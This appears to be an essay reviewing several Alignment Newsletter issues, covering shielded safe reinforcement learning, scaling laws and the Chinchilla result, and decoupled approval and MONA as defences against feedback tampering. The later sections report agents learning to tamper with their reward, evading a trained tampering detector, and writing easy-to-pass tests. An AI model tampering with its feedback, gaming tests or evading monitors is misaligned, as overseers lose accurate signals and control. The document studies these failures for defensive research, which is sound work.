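The highlight of #124 was *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020), by Greg Anderson and colleagues. A simple way to discourage accidents during exploration is to penalize them heavily, but the agent has to cause at least one to discover the penalty. Anderson and colleagues designed their system, Revel, to guarantee safety throughout training.

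They built on the idea of a shield. In an earlier paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, the shield watches the agent's actions and corrects only those that would break a safety rule. Suppose a cart is on a track with a wall at the 10-metre mark. At each step the cart can stay still or move up to 2 metres, and when it moves it may overshoot by up to half a metre. If the agent proposes to move 2 metres towards the wall from the 7-metre mark, the shield allows it, because the cart will end up no further than 9.5 metres. From 8 metres, the same move could take the cart to 10.5, so the shield replaces it with a safe one, such as staying still.

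The shield needs a worst-case model, which lists every state that might follow from an action. It also needs an invariant, which is a set of safe states that the cart can never leave while it follows the backup policy, under any outcome the model allows. Here, all positions short of the wall form an invariant for the policy of staying still.

Earlier methods usually computed one shield for the whole environment and kept it fixed. That shield has to be correct everywhere, so it is hard to compute and may forbid many harmless actions. Revel fits the shield to the agent's current policy and updates it as the agent learns. Shah particularly liked this. He thought machine learning handles large problems partly because it can ignore nearly all possible inputs, and a shield for one policy can likewise ignore states the policy never reaches.

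Updating the shield by proving that the agent's neural network is safe after each change would take far too long. Anderson and colleagues tried Marabou, a leading tool for analysing neural networks, on a network from one of their simpler tasks, and it could not verify a single property within half an hour. Training requires thousands of checks, and even a thousand half-hour checks would take about three weeks.

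Revel avoids this by proving things only about a simpler "symbolic" policy, made of a few linear rules that each apply in one region. The designer writes the first such policy by hand, and Revel then repeats three steps:

1. **Lift.** Revel trains a neural network to imitate the symbolic policy, then combines the two. The agent does what the network proposes if every possible result stays inside the invariant, and otherwise does what the symbolic policy prescribes.
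2. **Update.** The agent acts in the environment with this combined policy, and ordinary reinforcement learning improves the network. The symbolic policy and the invariant stay the same, so the agent remains safe even if the network gets worse.
3. **Project.** Revel looks for a new symbolic policy that imitates the improved combination, and proves that it is safe. It then enlarges the invariant until it can no longer prove safety.

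In the cart example, the first symbolic policy might be to stay still. After some training, projection might produce the rule "move 2 metres if the wall is more than 2.5 metres away, otherwise stay still". It is easy to check that a cart following this rule never hits the wall, and the rule is a much better backup than staying still if the cart needs to get somewhere.

### Results and objections

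Anderson and colleagues tested Revel on ten control tasks, including balancing a pendulum, getting a car up a hill, steering round obstacles and keeping a safe distance behind another car. Revel never broke a safety rule during training. They compared it with DDPG, a standard algorithm with no safety constraint, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which is designed to keep violations rare. Both entered unsafe states. Revel could also learn better policies than an agent whose shield never changed. Early in training, the shield overruled the network up to 20% of the time. By the end, it no longer intervened in several tasks, because the network had learned that running into the shield led to lower rewards.

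The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020) published the four reviews of the paper. One reviewer worried that a network trained by imitation might not copy the safe policy exactly. Anderson and colleagues answered that safety did not depend on the network, and the reviewer accepted this. Reviewers also asked how long the method took, where the first shield came from, and whether linear rules would still work in complicated environments that need very many regions. Training took eight to ten hours on a six-core desktop computer, and the first shields were trivial, such as never moving the robot. The summary review was a borderline accept. Its main concern was the time needed to update the policy, though the reviewers agreed that this did not detract from the method's merits.

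All four reviewers also questioned the worst-case model, which Revel needs from the start and never revises. Anderson and colleagues replied that any proof about future states needs such a model, and that the model can be quite crude. For the car-following task, it only limits how hard the cars can brake and accelerate. But those limits have to be right. If a wet track lets the cart in the example roll a metre and a half farther than the model allows, a move that the shield permits from the 7-metre mark can send the cart into the wall, and the error won't show up in the proof.

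In Alignment Newsletter #124, Shah said he thought the real challenge in using formal proofs for alignment was that people often cannot state exactly what counts as safe. Since Revel's invariant changes during training, he suggested that people could use feedback to extend it gradually, like an "expanding whitelist" of permitted states. Revel itself enlarges only the set of states it can prove safe, and its definition of an accident is fixed in advance.

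Researchers have since relaxed the need for a model more than the need for a definition of safety. Another paper in #124, by Nathan Hunt and colleagues, had already shown that an agent could learn from raw images if an object detector converted them into the simple description the shield needed, provided the detector made few errors. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps strict guarantees and handles larger problems than earlier methods, but it limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state instead of ruling one out. The designer must still know the parts of the environment's behaviour that affect safety. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) learn a model from data, using a statistical method that also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Bethell, Gerasimou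 and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) go further in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding* and use no prior knowledge of the environment. A shield that has to learn what is dangerous cannot guarantee that it will prevent the first accident, and that guarantee was what made Revel attractive.

### Other items in the two issues

In #123, Shah summarised a post by Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued that people using AGI forecasts to plan should focus on the last moment when they could still prevent an AI takeover, rather than the date of the takeover itself. The same issue covered Foretell, a forecasting project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Foretell broke large questions, such as whether tensions between the United States and China would grow, into measurable ones on topics such as trade and visas, and the crowd's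 forecasts pointed to growing tensions. In #124, Shah described work by Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues that modified a precise method of verifying neural networks so that it needed far less computation. For one network that recognises handwritten digits, they proved that small malicious changes could not cause an error on 87.8% of the test images. Faster but less precise methods could prove this for only 0.4%.

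## 11 and 26 November: how models improve with size, and how to stop an agent tampering with its feedback

Issue #125 returned to the overall progress of AI, highlighting OpenAI's work on scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, its data or its training computation. Cotra's timelines report had used such laws to estimate how much data a brain-sized model would need. But OpenAI had derived its earlier laws from models that predict text, and it was unclear how far they applied to anything else.

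In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained one type of neural network, the transformer, in four domains: images, video, images with captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems. The models ranged from about 10,000 to about a billion parameters. Each predicted the next item from the ones before it, as a phone keyboard does with words. The items were pixel colour values in images and the characters of the answer in mathematics problems.

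### The law and its floor

One formula fitted the results in all four domains:

L = L∞ + (x₀/x)^α

L is the loss, and x is the model's number of parameters, training computation or amount of data, whichever limits the model. The second term, the "reducible loss", shrinks towards zero as x grows. The exponent α sets how fast it shrinks, and x₀ is the value of x at which this term equals 1. L∞ is the "irreducible loss", which remains however large x becomes.

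For images of 8×8 pixels, with x as the number of parameters, L∞ was 3.12, x₀ was 80 and α was 0.24. The formula gives a reducible loss of about 0.10 for a model with a million parameters and 0.02 for one with a billion. The total loss falls only from 3.22 to 3.14, so a graph of it looks almost flat, but the reducible loss falls by four-fifths. Models of larger images have smaller exponents, so they improve more slowly with size. Halving the reducible loss takes a model about 18 times larger at 8×8 pixels and about 200 times larger at 32×32.

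Henighan and colleagues interpreted L∞ as the randomness of the data itself. For example, a model that gives heads a probability of 1/2 when predicting a fair coin has an average loss of 1 bit per flip, and no model can do better. A model that wrongly gives heads a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits on heads and about 0.42 on tails, which averages to about 1.21. Of this, 1 bit comes from the coin's randomness (its entropy) and about 0.21 from the model's error (the Kullback–Leibler divergence).

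This interpretation assumes that a transformer of unlimited size, with unlimited data, would predict as well as anything could. If it would not, L∞ also includes the transformer's own limitations. One reader on LessWrong suggested testing whether people can predict the data with a loss below the supposed floor. If they can, the data's true randomness is lower than that floor. In mathematics, each question determines its answer, so the true randomness is zero. But on problems harder than those in training, the fitted floor was 0.28 when x was model size and 0.14 when x was computation, which already raises a doubt about the interpretation. For language, Henighan and colleagues could not estimate a floor, even with results from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

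### What a small gain in loss is worth

Making a model larger can improve its performance on a related task even when most of its original loss is irreducible. Henighan and colleagues found this using ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32×32 pixels. They took models trained to predict pixels and trained them further to name the object in the picture. The pixel loss was already close to its floor in models with more than ten million parameters, but classification errors kept falling along a smooth power law as the models grew beyond that size. Models trained only to classify eventually got worse as they grew.

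The last small improvements in predicting pixels therefore seem to involve much of what a model needs to recognise objects. This is good evidence that a model can still be learning something useful as its loss curve flattens, though it comes from one task with very small pictures.

Other results showed less benefit from size. When two models of different sizes had the same loss on ordinary mathematics problems, they did about equally well on harder ones, so size itself did not help them go beyond the training problems. The best image-generating model used only about 10% of the information in a caption, and the fitted trend suggests that a model would need about three trillion parameters to use 20%.

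The contributor Asya, who summarised the paper in Alignment Newsletter #125, thought that smooth scaling was probably a feature of most generative models. Asya mainly wanted to know how a lower loss translates into performance on tasks people care about, and whether even 100,000 times more computation would make such models transformative. Shah was more interested in the mathematics results. The loss fell as smoothly there as elsewhere, even though people usually think that mathematics requires reasoning. He suggested that "reasoning" is just a name for a certain level of capability, which models would reach gradually. No model had reached it yet, so he thought a sudden jump was still possible, but he wouldn't bet on one.

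Readers who commented on the issue only praised it, but others debated the paper under a post by gwern (2020), a writer on AI who concluded in *October 2020 News* (2020) that "GPT-3 was not a fluke". One reader thought that a model with human-level text prediction could become a capable agent if developers added a program to search through possible plans, as DeepMind's AlphaZero does for board games. Another replied that long-term planning would need a separate breakthrough, because a board game has a short list of legal moves and the real world does not. The scaling laws could not settle the disagreement because they predict a model's loss, not what people can build with it.

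Asya's question was a good one. In July 2022, Shah described DeepMind's Gopher models, which had all trained on the same amount of text. The larger ones did much better on questions about medicine and science, but were little better or even worse at mathematics and logical reasoning. Models have since become very good at mathematics, but developers have also changed how they train models, so this only partly supports Shah's idea that the ability comes smoothly with scale.

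### How large a model to train

A developer with a fixed amount of computation can train a large model on little data or a smaller one on more. Henighan and colleagues found that the best model size grew as a power of the computation, with an exponent between 0.64 and 0.75 in every domain, including language. With an exponent of 0.7, a developer with ten times the computation should train a model five times larger on twice the data. They had not expected the exponent to be so similar across such different kinds of data.

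Henighan and colleagues also noticed that their formulas could not all hold indefinitely. One formula predicted the loss for a given amount of computation, and another gave the lowest loss possible with a given amount of data. If developers kept putting most of their extra computation into larger models, the first formula would eventually predict a lower loss than the second allowed. They suggested that beyond some point the best use of extra computation might shift towards data.

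The advice changed in 2022, when Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, usually called the Chinchilla paper. Shah explained it in issue #173 (text in *Explore every episode of the podcast Alignment Newsletter Podcast*). In the method he liked best, the researchers fixed an amount of computation, trained models of several sizes with it, and fitted a curve to find the size with the lowest loss. They repeated this for other amounts and found that the best size grew in proportion to computation raised to a power of about 0.5. OpenAI's original study of language models had estimated a power of 0.74.

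With ten times the computation, a developer should therefore train a model 3.2 times larger on 3.2 times the data. Under the earlier law, the model would be 5.5 times larger, with 1.8 times the data. With a thousand times the computation, the best model is about 32 times larger, compared with 166 times under the earlier law. DeepMind tested this by training Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests.

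Shah thought this should shorten the timelines of anyone who simply extrapolated AI progress, because developers could now get more from the same computation. The effect on Cotra's method was less clear. Her anchors start from a model of a given size, and under the new law that model needs much more data, and therefore more computation, than she had assumed. If nothing else changed, her method would predict transformative AI later. A forecaster might also conclude that a smaller model would be enough, but Shah saw no obvious reason to.

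### When scaling laws hold

Henighan and colleagues had no explanation for why such different kinds of data follow the same formula. Millidge (2025) argues in *The Scaling Laws Are In Our Stars, Not Ourselves* that the cause is mainly the data. Natural images and text contain a few strong patterns and many progressively weaker ones, and the strengths of these patterns follow a power law. A network learns the strong patterns first, so each further improvement is harder to achieve. On this view, any sufficiently flexible network should show a power law, and its design affects only the details. This fits the 2020 results, in which the law kept the same form but α varied between kinds of data.

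But the design of a model can matter more than that. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) surveyed later research and found that several kinds of model often depart from the traditional laws, including those that use only some of their parameters at a time, those that look up documents, and those that combine text with images. Henighan and colleagues had found regular trends in models that combine text with images, but only for one type of transformer.

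A good fit also depends on a training process that already works well. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) argues that smooth improvement appears only after researchers have removed other bottlenecks, such as an unsuitable training objective or computer systems that cannot support large runs. A scaling law is therefore a good guide to the effect of enlarging a method that works, but a poor guide to whether a new method will work. The Chinchilla paper found that earlier trends, though they looked very regular, had led developers to train models that were too large for their data.

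### Why ordinary training rewards tampering

The highlight of Alignment Newsletter #126 was about what an agent learns when it can alter its own feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user for a satisfaction rating. Training it for high ratings encourages it to be useful, but also to gradually change the user's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy, because both can earn high ratings.

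The paper came from DeepMind, Shah's new employer. Ngo and his co-authors thank Shah in the acknowledgements for extensive discussions of the ideas, so Shah's decision to highlight the paper is weaker evidence than usual that it stood out.

Shah's summary begins with an earlier proposal, current reward-function optimisation, in which an agent judges its plans by the reward function it has now. A plan to rewrite that function scores badly because the current function gives no credit for the rewriting. But the agent needs a model of the world to try out its plans. Uesato and colleagues wanted a method that worked with ordinary reinforcement learning, without such a model.

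They used approval feedback, in which a supervisor scores how good an action is overall, including its long-term consequences, instead of rewarding results as they occur. The agent can then be "myopic", choosing the action with the highest expected approval at each step and ignoring later scores. This removes any reason to prepare an opportunity for tampering several steps ahead. However, even a myopic agent will learn to take an action that changes the score it receives for that same action.

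One solution is to have the agent propose each action and wait for a score before acting, so that the action cannot affect its own score, but this would be far too slow. Decoupled approval gets a similar result by drawing two actions independently from the agent's policy at each step. The agent carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other, and training uses the score only to make the scored action more or less likely.

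In a toy case with the same numbers as an example in the paper, the safe action merits a score of 1. Tampering merits 0 but adds 10 to any feedback the agent receives at that step. The agent is equally likely to choose either action.

| Action taken | Score when asked about the safe action | Score when asked about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 0 |
| Tampering | 11 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

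In ordinary training, the agent gets feedback on the action it just took. The safe action gets 1 and tampering gets 10, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, tampering adds 10 to the feedback on half of all questions, whichever action they are about. The safe action then averages 6 and tampering averages 5, so the agent learns to prefer the safe action. If the agent tampered 90% of the time, the averages would be 10 and 9, and the safe action would still lead by 1.

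### The proof and a surprising failure

Uesato and colleagues proved this for "additive query-independent" corruption, which means that tampering adds some amount to the feedback and the amount does not depend on which action the agent asked about. In policy-gradient training, each update is the score multiplied by the direction that makes the queried action more likely. The average effect of the corruption is therefore:

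E[corruption × direction] = E[corruption] × E[direction] = 0

The first step works because the agent draws the two actions independently. The second works because probabilities must add up to 1, so making one action more likely makes others less likely, and these changes average to zero over all the actions the policy might draw. On average, the agent therefore learns what it would have learned from honest feedback.

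A second algorithm, based on Q-learning, keeps a running estimate of each action's value. Independent draws were not quite enough for this algorithm. When the agent's estimates happen to favour tampering, it both tampers more and asks about tampering more, so over training as a whole, questions about tampering coincide with inflated scores, although neither causes the other. Uesato and colleagues corrected this by giving more weight to questions that the agent was unlikely to ask. They ran the toy case 100 times from random starting estimates and counted the runs in which the agent's estimates favoured the safe action more than 80% of the time. The corrected version succeeded in 98 runs, the uncorrected one in 15, and ordinary approval training in none.

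### Tampering in REALab

To test larger neural networks, the researchers used REALab, a simulated 3D world in which the agent's feedback is a score represented by the distance between two blocks. The agent can change this distance by pushing or throwing a block. In the main task, the agent earns 1 point for each small apple and 10 for a large one behind a locked door. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the score the agent saw ever differed from the true score by more than 10.

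| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

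The last agent had nothing to gain by moving the blocks, so 6% is roughly the rate of accidents. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matched that rate. But most of the improvement over ordinary training came from myopic approval, and decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. In a second task, approval alone reduced tampering to 1%, though the supervisor's scores also discouraged tampering in that task. Decoupling made a much clearer difference in 1,000 small random environments where the corruption was large. The decoupled policy-gradient agent reached at least 80% of the supervisor's own performance in all of them, while the approval agent did so in only 35%.

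The failure of the penalty is perhaps the most useful result for practice. Uesato and colleagues trained a detector to recognise tampering, and it missed no cases when they tested it on an agent it hadn't been trained on. But an agent trained against the detector learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval doesn't rely on recognising tampering. Unlike a shield, it leaves the agent free to tamper and only removes the reward for doing so.

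The guarantee fails if an action raises only the scores for questions about itself. If tampering in the toy case adds 10 only when the agent asks about tampering, the safe action averages 1 and tampering averages 5, so the agent learns to tamper. If the agent started out tampering less than 10% of the time, tampering would average less than 1 and the agent would learn the safe action. Uesato and colleagues suspected that their method might often work for this reason even where the proof does not apply, but they did not prove it.

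The method also needs accurate approval. In the experiments, the approval came from a neural network that had learned the task with access to the true rewards, and training took about 100 million steps. A human supervisor could not give feedback nearly that many times, and would have to judge actions whose results nobody had seen.

### From decoupled approval to MONA

Shah later worked on the myopic part of this approach. *MONA*, by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, describes a method that they and four colleagues published in 2025, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". For example, an AI might first write the tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards both steps if the program passes, so the AI may learn to write tests that are easy to pass. With MONA, an overseer scores the tests by how useful they seem likely to be, and a later pass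 adds nothing to that score. The AI therefore gains nothing from a trick spread over several steps, even if the overseer would never have noticed it.

In return, developers give up some of the power of reinforcement learning, because the AI also has no reason to learn a good long-term strategy whose early steps look pointless to the overseer. MONA is meant for multi-step tricks, so it does not remove the reward for a single action that inflates its own score. Uesato and colleagues had pointed out that this gap could matter more as actions become larger. If one "action" is an instruction that sets off a long series of smaller steps, that action can include the whole act of tampering. They saw this as a reason to decouple feedback as well.

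### Other items in the two issues

In #125, Shah summarised a post by John Wentworth about models that develop goals of their own during training. Wentworth argued that researchers should correct the incentives that favour such models, because they would also favour harmless-looking habits that exploit the same flaws. Asya summarised a paper that found that the number of trials agents needed to reach a given score on Atari games had halved every 10 to 18 months. The issue also covered Microsoft software for training models with over a trillion parameters and two methods that help an agent reuse what it has learned when its rewards change. The shorter items in #126 included *The Grey Hoodie Project*, the paper on industry funding that Shah had declined to judge.
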